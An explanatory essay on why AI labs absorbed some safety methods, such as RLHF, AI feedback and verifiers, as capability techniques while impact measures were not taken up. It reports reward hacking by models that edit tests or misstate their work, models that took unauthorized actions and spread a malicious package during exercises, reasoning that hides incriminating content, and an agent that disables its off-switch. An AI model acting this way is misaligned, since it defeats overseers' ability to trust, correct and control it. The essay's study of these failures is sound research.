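# Why AI labs turned some safety methods into capability techniques and not others

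## What does it mean for a safety method to be absorbed as a capability technique?

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues something its designers never intended. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed many specific methods for training, restraining and inspecting AI models. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have adopted some of these methods much more than others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, entered modern AI partly as a safety proposal and is now a standard part of making chatbots useful. Impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing its surroundings, came from similar concerns but have not become a comparable part of commercial training.

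The unequal treatment matters because a safety method that also improves the product gets commercial money and engineering, but the research behind it then speeds up the technology that worried the researchers. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of an AI safety textbook, advises that researchers should watch for this side effect.

"Capability" here means what a model can do. The essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* roughly defines capabilities work as expanding the abilities of AI systems, and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and faithful to human values. The two overlap on reliability, since a model that stops inventing facts becomes both safer and better at its tasks.

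### How post-training works

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining, engineers adjust its billions of internal numbers (its parameters) until it assigns high probability to the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of writing. Such a model can continue a document, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards, and much of it consists of a loop:

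1. The model receives a prompt and produces one or more outputs. It works with probabilities, so the same prompt can yield quite different outputs. Seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, the model goes by the name of "policy".
2. Each output gets a score. The score may come from a person, from a second model or from a program that checks the answer.
3. An algorithm changes the parameters slightly, so that high-scoring outputs become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely.
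4. The changed model produces fresh outputs, and the loop starts again.

In symbols, let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the score. The loop tries to raise the average score $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$. The simplest way to do so is to move $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

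where $b$ is a baseline such as the average score for that prompt. An output that beats the baseline becomes more probable and an output that falls short becomes less so. Nothing in the formula refers to the reason for a high score. If the scorer has a weakness, the loop will push the policy towards it, and the result is reward hacking: a high score without the behaviour that the designers wanted.

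The best-known worked example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked the model's outputs, and a reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts to predict which outputs people prefer. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updated the language model on 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model alone scoring its outputs. The researchers included a KL penalty, which penalizes the language model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model.

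### Absorption and three other outcomes

A lab absorbs a safety method when it routinely uses the method to train or run its models because the method makes them more capable or more useful. The lab's reason matters most, so a method counts as absorbed if a lab with no interest in safety would still use it.

RLHF passes this test easily, but the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 do not. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the document Anthropic published about it at release, separate classifiers block potentially dangerous cybersecurity exchanges and will keep blocking some benign ones "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic has reduced false alarms since it launched the previous model, Fable 5, but a customer with a harmless request still sometimes gets less than the model could give. This is cost-only adoption, in which a lab uses a method even though it adds refusals,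 expense or delay and does not improve performance.

Labs use other methods only in research or audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, describes how researchers used interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity, to investigate why the model behaved as it did. Such work can inform a decision about release without becoming part of the training loop.

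Finally, labs may drop a method, or never take it up beyond early experiments. Impact measures are the most likely example, since they don't appear in any of the lab training descriptions discussed below. Dropped methods are hard to document, however, because labs have little reason to announce that they have lost interest in a technique.

The four outcomes describe how a particular lab uses a method at a particular time. A lab might use a technique for auditing this year and for training next year, and two labs might treat the same technique differently.

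### The methods that labs absorbed

RLHF is the clearest case of a safety method that became a capability technique. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from tasks for which nobody can write down a good score, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. If a designer uses a simple substitute, the system may score well without doing what the designer wants. The paper links this difficulty to concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, citing the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among other work.

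Their solution was to learn the score from comparisons. A contractor watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The reward model $\hat r$ then had to predict these choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum \hat r_1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum \hat r_1\right)+\exp\left(\sum \hat r_2\right)},$$

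where each sum adds up the predicted reward over one clip. The greater the gap between the two totals, the more confident the prediction. Meanwhile the agent trained on the predicted reward. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with simulated robots and Atari games, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

OpenAI used the same idea to make a product, InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. These results measure usefulness on the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, and do not show that the model had learned new facts or skills. An initial version did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation.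 Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

The extra computing was small relative to the gain. Training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The team concluded that, for its customers' tasks at the time, more alignment work was a better investment than a bigger model. It added that a technique with a high alignment tax "might not see adoption".

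AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) argued that people will not be able to supervise every aspect of AI behaviour once systems match or exceed human abilities, so AI systems should help supervise other AI systems. The procedure, developed at Anthropic, used around ten written principles, called the "constitution", and had two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts that people had written to draw out harmful replies. It then criticised its answer against one principle and rewrote it, repeating this several times, and a fresh model learned to imitate the final versions. In the second stage, this model produced pairs of answers, and a model judged which answer fitted a principle better. These judgements were used to train a reward model, which then guided further training by reinforcement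 learning.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant at least as harmless as assistants trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the method was partly designed to reduce evasion. It also still used human labels for helpfulness. The experiment therefore shows that a model can supply the scores for one quality, but not that this improves general ability. Labs probably find the method attractive for other reasons. Bai and colleagues listed faster iteration among their motives, because nobody has to collect a new set of human labels when the objective changes.

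In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries. They wanted to help people judge work that is hard to check, a problem that safety researchers call scalable oversight. Labellers who could see the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. Large models, but not small ones, could also use critiques of their own summaries to write better ones, a result that had little to do with oversight. With carefully selected critiques, the large models improved their summaries more than when they were simply asked to try again. Six months later, critique and revision formed the opening stage of Constitutional AI.

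Trained verifiers, which are models that estimate whether a solution is correct, fit least comfortably in this group. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a GPT-3 model produce 100 solutions to each school-level problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved performance on their test about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Beyond about 400 solutions per problem, performance began to fall, apparently because the larger search found wrong solutions that the verifier ranked highly. This is a small-scale form of reward hacking that comes from selecting among solutions, without any training of the policy.

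Two years later, a partly overlapping OpenAI team made an explicit safety argument for verifiers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared verifiers trained only on final answers with verifiers trained on human labels for every reasoning step. A model rewarded for its final answer can reach it by bad reasoning. Training on step labels rewards reasoning that people endorse and can follow more easily. With 800,000 step labels, the stepwise verifier picked out a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems in a subset of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. It beat both the answer-only verifier and a majority vote among solutions. Lightman and colleagues claimed a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer way of supervising was also more effective.

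That claim needs two qualifications. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found similar final performance from the two kinds of supervision on easier, grade-school problems. The 2023 experiments also used the verifier only to choose among finished solutions. The researchers did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the verifier's scores, and left that as a natural next step.

The numbers in this group come from models of 2017 to 2023. They help explain why labs took an interest, but they don't measure what each method contributes to a model in 2026. The methods can still do the same jobs. Human preferences can provide a score for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. AI feedback can do the same for far more outputs than people could read. A critique can turn a poor answer into a better one for the model to imitate, and a verifier can rank solutions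 or reward them. Each of these gives an optimiser a signal it can use, which is the basis of the training-signal explanation of absorption.

### Three meanings of "safety method"

Whether this history shows safety research contributing to capabilities depends on what makes something a safety method. A method can be classed as one because of who proposed it, why they proposed it, or what it does, and methods often meet some of these criteria but not others.

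RLHF only partly qualifies as a safety method by the test of origin. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Their own contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks and much more complex behaviour. RLHF does qualify by the test of motive, because their 2017 paper cites misalignment as a reason for the work, along with the wish to extend reinforcement learning to new tasks.

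Judging a method by its effects is harder still. InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should have come from the supplied text. It also produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. That advantage disappeared without the request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for toxic text. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. Much of the training's effect was to make the model more likely to follow instructions, which is safe or unsafe depending on the instructions.

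Labs seem to have absorbed RLHF's training method as a capability technique, but not its use in teaching models to refuse. RLHF pushes a model towards whatever the raters reward, so a lab that rewards only helpfulness gets the commercial benefit without the restraint. Bai and colleagues found a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in models trained on human feedback, so rewarding both can make a model less helpful. The two parts can be separated in practice, since Anthropic tested "helpful-only" versions of Claude Opus 4.6 without the harmlessness training. But the method also had a safety rationale of its own, which was to convey goals that nobody can write down, and it still serves that purpose when the goal is only a useful answer.

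Motive does not always settle whether a technique is a safety method either. Cobbe and colleagues developed verifiers to improve performance at mathematics and gave no safety reason, whereas Lightman and colleagues gave both safety and capability reasons for a closely related technique. The most workable convention is to call something a safety method when influential early work on it offered safety as a reason, and to treat its effects as a separate question. Under that convention, verifiers that judge each step of a solution count as safety methods, while those that judge only the answer are closely related but fall outside the group.

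### What counts as evidence of use

A lab counts as using a method only when its own paper or system card reports the use. The rule is strict because outsiders cannot inspect a training run. A research paper shows that a lab tried a method, but only sometimes shows that the lab put it into a product.

For RLHF and AI feedback, the evidence extends to February 2026, when Anthropic listed both as post-training techniques in the Opus 4.6 system card. Anthropic does not say how much either contributed, or how much AI feedback made the model more useful rather than more harmless. For self-critique and stepwise verifiers, the published evidence comes mainly from research papers, so it is less certain that they were absorbed.

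A lab's silence about a method is weak evidence that the lab doesn't use it. Training recipes are trade secrets, and a lab gains little by describing a good one to competitors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, describes post-training only as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in the company's constitution, and names no method. The September card for Fable 5.1 has nearly the same sentence. These sentences alone could mislead a reader into thinking that Anthropic had stopped using RLHF by June.

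Other passages suggest otherwise. In both cards, Anthropic reports that crowdworkers help improve its models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the contents of the training corpus. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic also reviews training data for signs that the model was aware of its grader and for reward hacking in reinforcement learning environments. Both checks make sense only if something scored the outputs. The simplest reading is that Anthropic still uses human preferences in training but now describes that training in less detail.

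## What became of the five problems in the 2016 agenda?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) contained several ideas behind today's training methods. It described five research problems and suggested ways to attack each. Its six authors, then at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to discuss the risks of AI without relying on scenarios about superintelligence. They concentrated on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design.

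Labs now work on all five problems in some form, but they use only some of the methods the paper suggested. Absorption and the other outcomes therefore apply to individual methods, and methods suggested for the same problem can have different outcomes.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Amodei and colleagues illustrated the problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office, and grouped them by where the design fails.

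Two of the problems arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. If the reward covers only cleaning, the robot may knock over a vase to finish faster, which is a negative side effect. If the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it may shut off its vision, which is reward hacking.

Scalable supervision, or scalable oversight, concerns an objective that is correct but impractical to check often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object.

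The remaining two problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, come from the learning process and occur even when the objective is correct. A robot that learns by trial and error needs safe exploration because it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift occurs when a system encounters situations that differ from those it learned in. For example, a robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office.

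Research on side effects and safe exploration produced impact measures and constrained reinforcement learning, which have had little influence on how labs train language models. Research on the other three problems has had a more visible influence.

### Scalable supervision and the reward model

The real goal might be a result that would satisfy someone who inspected the office for several hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The paper mainly proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. An agent that ignored the unscored attempts would learn very slowly, so the challenge is to learn from those too.

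Amodei and colleagues listed several ways to do this. The most important in hindsight was supervised reward learning, which means training a model to predict the reward and then using it to score the attempts nobody has labelled. This is the central idea of RLHF, so the learned reward model grew out of the 2016 proposal rather than replacing it. Paul Christiano co-wrote both the agenda and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which used the kinds of test task the agenda had suggested.

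The main change was in the labels. The 2016 setup assumed that a true reward exists and that the agent sometimes sees it. The comparisons used in 2017 don't require a true reward, which made the method suitable for judging chatbot answers.

Two other suggestions were to use unscored attempts to improve the agent's predictions of future reward or its model of how the environment responds. These were probably less useful for chatbots. While a chatbot writes an answer, its "environment" is just the text so far plus the next word, so there is nothing to learn about how it responds. This reasoning doesn't apply to agents that use software tools.

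Distant supervision was a different proposal, in which people give a system general hints instead of judging individual outputs. For example, a user might write rules that each generate many rough labels. Constitutional AI similarly uses a few written principles to produce a large set of judgements. But it depends on a language model that can apply a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer", and no such model was available when the 2016 paper was written. AI feedback is better seen as a replacement for distant supervision than as an adoption of it.

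"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent sets tasks for sub-agents and rewards them for completing those tasks. The sub-agents can delegate in turn. Current models do direct other models, but this doesn't show that a lab trained the sub-agents with nested rewards. As Amodei and colleagues foresaw, delegation also creates a risk that sub-agents may not serve the goals of the agent above them. While preparing the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found preliminary signs that the model sometimes gives users its sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

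"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that progress on semi-supervised learning would be useful "independent of its relevance to safety", and it was. It was foreseeable that labs would use this work to improve capabilities, because needing less feedback helps anyone who trains an agent.

In the 2016 paper, a person supplied the reliable judgement, and a quick approximation saved that person's time. Now a model often supplies the more careful judgement as well. When Anthropic searched its records for cases of unauthorized internet access, a first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan had flagged. An earlier, smaller search, also run by a model, had missed a batch of transcripts that contained an incident.

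*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. This makes supervision much cheaper, but the paper warns that human operators may struggle to verify the oversight system itself.

### Reward hacking: mostly engineering

For reward hacking, the paper offered ten preliminary remedies without favouring any. It also explained that the problem would keep coming back because a measure can track success well until a system optimises it hard. For example, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may normally be a good sign of how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.

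In 2026 labs still find reward hacking in the training of their best models. Anthropic reviewed summaries of roughly 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's reinforcement learning. In some of them the model edited or deleted tests so that its code would pass, or tried to meet the grading criteria it had inferred instead of doing the task. The clearest pattern was overconfidence. In one visual puzzle about folding a cube, the model privately guessed "B" because the problem looked familiar, then presented the answer as the result of analysis it hadn't done. A grader that checks only the final answer would reward a lucky guess as much as a solution.

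The plainest remedy, "careful engineering", is the closest to current practice. Amodei and colleagues meant testing, formal verification and sandboxes that keep an agent away from its own reward signal. Anthropic now says it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in how OpenAI grades outputs during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and used the time to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring.

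Repairing environments and graders has become part of capability work, at least for ordinary reward hacks. Customers don't want a coding agent that deletes failing tests, so even a lab with no interest in safety would fix the training environment that taught it to do that. Labs have less commercial reason to adopt the stricter isolation, which mostly adds delay and expense.

Labs also took up "reward pretraining", the proposal to train a reward function in advance and hold it fixed so that the agent can't influence it. InstructGPT's reward model worked roughly this way. But a fixed model can still be wrong about some inputs. Amodei and colleagues warned that a learned reward might give absurdly high scores to some unusual inputs, and the maths verifiers of 2021 had this weakness.

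"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed an adversarial reward function, an active checker that looks for behaviour that scores well but that a person would reject. According to the paper, the checker would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the agent. AI review of training transcripts resembles this idea, but Anthropic used the older Claude Opus 4.8 to review Opus 5, which Anthropic considers substantially stronger. Opus 4.8 could read Opus 5's written reasoning, which partly makes up for the gap. That advantage may shrink, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

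"Trip wires" survive mainly as tests. The original idea was to plant a weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and to stop the agent if it exploited it. Labs now give models tasks with no legitimate solution and count how often they cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat reduced the rates to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The newer model followed the instruction better, but 20% is still high for a model told not to cheat.

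The monitoring that labs now run is much more extensive than a trip wire. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Nothing in these accounts resembles other items on the 2016 list, such as capping the reward or blinding the agent to how its reward is produced. Labs may use such methods without saying so, but Opus 5 tends to infer the grading criteria, which suggests that any blinding is far from complete.

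These measures have not solved the problem. Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, so falling rates on a fixed test may overstate the progress.

### Distributional shift: more data instead of better statistics

The paper treated distributional shift more mathematically than the other four problems. It described a system trained on inputs from one distribution, $p_0$, and used on inputs from another, $p^*$. Amodei and colleagues wanted the system to often perform well on $p^*$ and to detect when it was performing badly.

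One method they discussed is importance weighting. It assumes that the correct answer to a given input does not change between training and use, only how often each input occurs. If $\ell(x,y)$ is the system's error on input $x$ with correct answer $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ell(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right].$$

A kind of input that makes up 1% of the training data but 20% of actual use counts twenty times as much. With these weights, engineers can estimate the system's error in actual use from training examples, or retrain the system. When $p_0(x)$ is close to zero, a few examples carry enormous weights and the estimate becomes useless. The method also rests on an assumption that can't be tested, so it can fail without anyone noticing. For a language model, the input may be a long conversation or hours of work with software tools, and it is hard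 to see how anyone could estimate the ratio reliably.

Other proposals made weaker assumptions. Unsupervised risk estimation, for instance, tries to estimate a system's error rate from unlabelled data by assuming something about how its errors arise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also mentioned a much simpler option, which was to train a system on several distributions and hope that it works on a new one. One of its authors had already found that this helped in speech recognition.

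Only the simple option resembles current practice. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on a mixture of internet text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then used reinforcement learning in thousands of environments. When the training data is this broad, fewer inputs are entirely new to the model. Labs would have wanted such data anyway because it makes models more generally capable, so the agenda deserves little credit for the choice. It is also uncertain how much of the problem the added breadth has removed, since the lab reports describe the training mixture but don't compare it with the statistical alternatives.

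Breadth has helped more with the paper's first aim than with its second. Opus 5 gives more accurate answers overall than Opus 4.8 but makes up slightly more factual claims. In the training review, Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes expressed doubt in its private reasoning but left it out of its answer. Unfamiliar inputs do not explain this failure, because it occurred on training tasks.

Good behaviour also transfers unevenly between settings. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as a web page. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, these attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts when it was coding and 29.7% when it was using a browser. The attackers and scenarios also differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the setting, but the coding result was still a poor predictor of the browser result. For Opus 5, the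 browser figure was 3.7%.

The most serious failures involved confusion between a test and the real world. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this severe, because they had never combined conflicting evidence about what was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

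Unfamiliar conditions explain why the tests missed the behaviour better than they explain the behaviour itself. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the same model took unauthorized actions even though the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. More varied training again helped. Adding alignment environments to the reinforcement learning reduced this kind of biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training.

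A form of distributional shift also affects testing, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that this limits what its alignment evaluations show about behaviour outside tests.

### The five problems in 2026

The outcomes below describe the methods proposed in 2016, except where an entry names a newer practice.

| Problem | Main proposals in 2016 | What labs use now | Outcome |
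|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Penalties for changing the environment or gaining influence over it | Tests for destructive actions; classifiers that block dangerous tool use | Penalties: not taken up |
| Reward hacking | Careful engineering, fixed reward models, adversarial checkers, trip wires and six others | Repaired environments and graders; AI review of transcripts; monitoring | Engineering and fixed reward models: absorbed. Trip wires: tests only. Broad monitoring, a newer practice: cost-only |
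| Scalable supervision | Reward prediction from few labels; distant supervision; hierarchical learning | Reward models and AI graders | Reward prediction: absorbed. Distant supervision: replaced by AI feedback. Hierarchical learning: no clear evidence of use |
| Safe exploration | Limits on risk, simulation, human checks on dangerous actions | Isolated training environments and network controls | Stricter isolation: cost-only. Constrained training: marginal |
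| Distributional shift | Importance weighting, error estimates from unlabelled data, training on several distributions | Broad pretraining and varied training environments | Varied training data: absorbed, mainly for capability. Statistical methods: no clear evidence of use |

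## Why were impact measures not used to train frontier models?

Impact measures score how much an agent changes its surroundings and subtract that score from its reward as a penalty. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested such penalties to limit side effects, and within three years researchers had turned the idea into working algorithms.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues developed one of these algorithms at DeepMind in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), so ignorance of the method doesn't explain why it is missing from the training descriptions that labs publish. In one of their examples, an agent that removes a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily. A designer could forbid that explicitly, but nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so an impact measure is meant to discourage side effects in general.

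### How the two main measures work

An impact penalty compares the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The simplest comparison measures how easily the agent could return to the baseline. But any irreversible action then receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

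Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many other states the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if the agent can never get there, and it shrinks by a constant factor for every step the journey takes. With a factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. For a current state $s$ and a baseline state $s'$, the measure is

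$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';z)-R(s;z),\,0\big),$$

where the sum runs over every possible state of the environment. Breaking one vase cuts off all the states in which that vase is whole. Breaking a hundred cuts off many more, so the penalty is larger.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task, and penalized actions that changed how well it could pursue them. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. With $N$ auxiliary goals, the agent trains on

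$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is and roughly corresponds to how much the designer distrusts the reward $R$. The plain average follows a later version of the DeepMind paper. Turner and colleagues instead divided the sum by the total of the auxiliary values when the agent does nothing, so that the units of the goals would not matter.

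The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble what the designer wants, because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine can no longer make any of its products. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to achieve the right one. If the reward turns out to be wrong, the designers can then correct it before the agent has done permanent damage.

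### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an agent to free disk space. The agent earns a reward of 1 for deleting a cache of temporary files and 1.2 for deleting a code repository, which is larger. The designer forgot that the repository matters. The auxiliary goals are to send email, document the program in the repository and rebuild that program.

| | Do nothing | Delete the cache | Delete the repository |
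|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Value for sending email | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value for documenting | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Value for rebuilding | 6 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Average absolute change | 0 | 0.17 | 4.33 |
| Score at $\lambda=0$ | 0 | 1 | **1.2** |
| Score at $\lambda=0.1$ | 0 | **0.98** | 0.77 |
| Score at $\lambda=10$ | **0** | −0.67 | −42.13 |

Without a penalty, the agent deletes the repository. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it deletes the cache instead. With a weight of 10, it does nothing, because the penalty for even the slower rebuild exceeds the reward for the task.

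The agent deletes the cache for any $\lambda$ between about 0.05 and 6, so the designer has plenty of room. Turner and colleagues suggested the cautious approach of starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which here is deleting the cache. However, the range depends on the scaling. If the designer divides by the total of the auxiliary values (24) instead of averaging over three goals, the range moves up eightfold and the agent still deletes the repository at $\lambda = 0.1$.

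Fewer values of $\lambda$ work when the same agent has to serve other users. Suppose a second user does want the repository deleted, so that doing so earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The score for obeying is $1-4.33\lambda$, which is positive only if $\lambda$ is below 0.23. An agent with $\lambda=1$ would treat the first user well but refuse the second. A lab that trains one model on thousands of kinds of task would need either a single $\lambda$ that suits all of them or a way to vary $\lambda$.

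### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

The early experiments took place in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. In one of them, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner where it can't be retrieved. Krakovna and colleagues scored this route as 0 and a slightly longer, safe route as 1. Agents with no penalty, or with the older penalty for making the baseline state unreachable, scored 0. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalty scored close to 1.

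These scores probably overstate how well the method works. For each penalty and world, the team tried eight values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that performed best on a hidden score that measured what the designer really wanted. A designer who had such a score could train the agent on it directly.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect. The agent usually had 30 random auxiliary reward functions, but as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect. This is the strongest evidence that goals overlap. If they did not, the researchers would have needed an enormous number of random functions before one happened to protect the right thing.

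The version of AUP that learned without a model of its environment failed in a world with an off-switch, which the agent could disable within its first two steps to avoid shutdown. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is only 1. It would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with being shut down. Looking several steps ahead solves this, but requires a model that can predict what will happen.

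Impact measures were harder to apply in larger worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a set of levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread across the board. The paper concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with a single random auxiliary reward. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead.

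That result weakens the common view that AUP works only in toy rooms. It also removes much of the overhead, since one auxiliary function replaced thirty. But SafeLife is still a game, where standing still is an obvious way to do nothing and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Much of the criticism of impact measures concerns the baseline, the state against which changes are measured. The obvious choice is the state in which the agent started. An agent that loses reward whenever the world departs from that state will try to prevent other people's changes as well as its own. Researchers call this clinginess, or interference. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Under a starting-state baseline, agents with either of the newer measures took the sushi off the belt, because no action can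 bring it back once someone has eaten it.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves the sushi problem but creates another, called offsetting. In a second test, a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earned a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so every moment it stayed intact counted as impact. Most versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

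The standard reply to both objections is the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced. It compares the agent's action at each step only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone? | Leaves the rescued vase alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes |
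| Never having acted | Yes | No, in most versions |
| Doing nothing at this step | Yes | Yes |

The reply works in these tests, but it depends on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent driving along a winding road will crash if it does nothing at any moment. Since the crash would have ruined the upholstery anyway, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but then someone has to specify a sensible default for every task, which a general measure was supposed to avoid.

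### Good changes and bad changes

AUP is value-neutral, meaning that it penalizes a change according to its size, whether or not anyone would welcome it. The formula above penalizes an action that makes the agent better at an auxiliary goal as much as one that makes it worse by the same amount.

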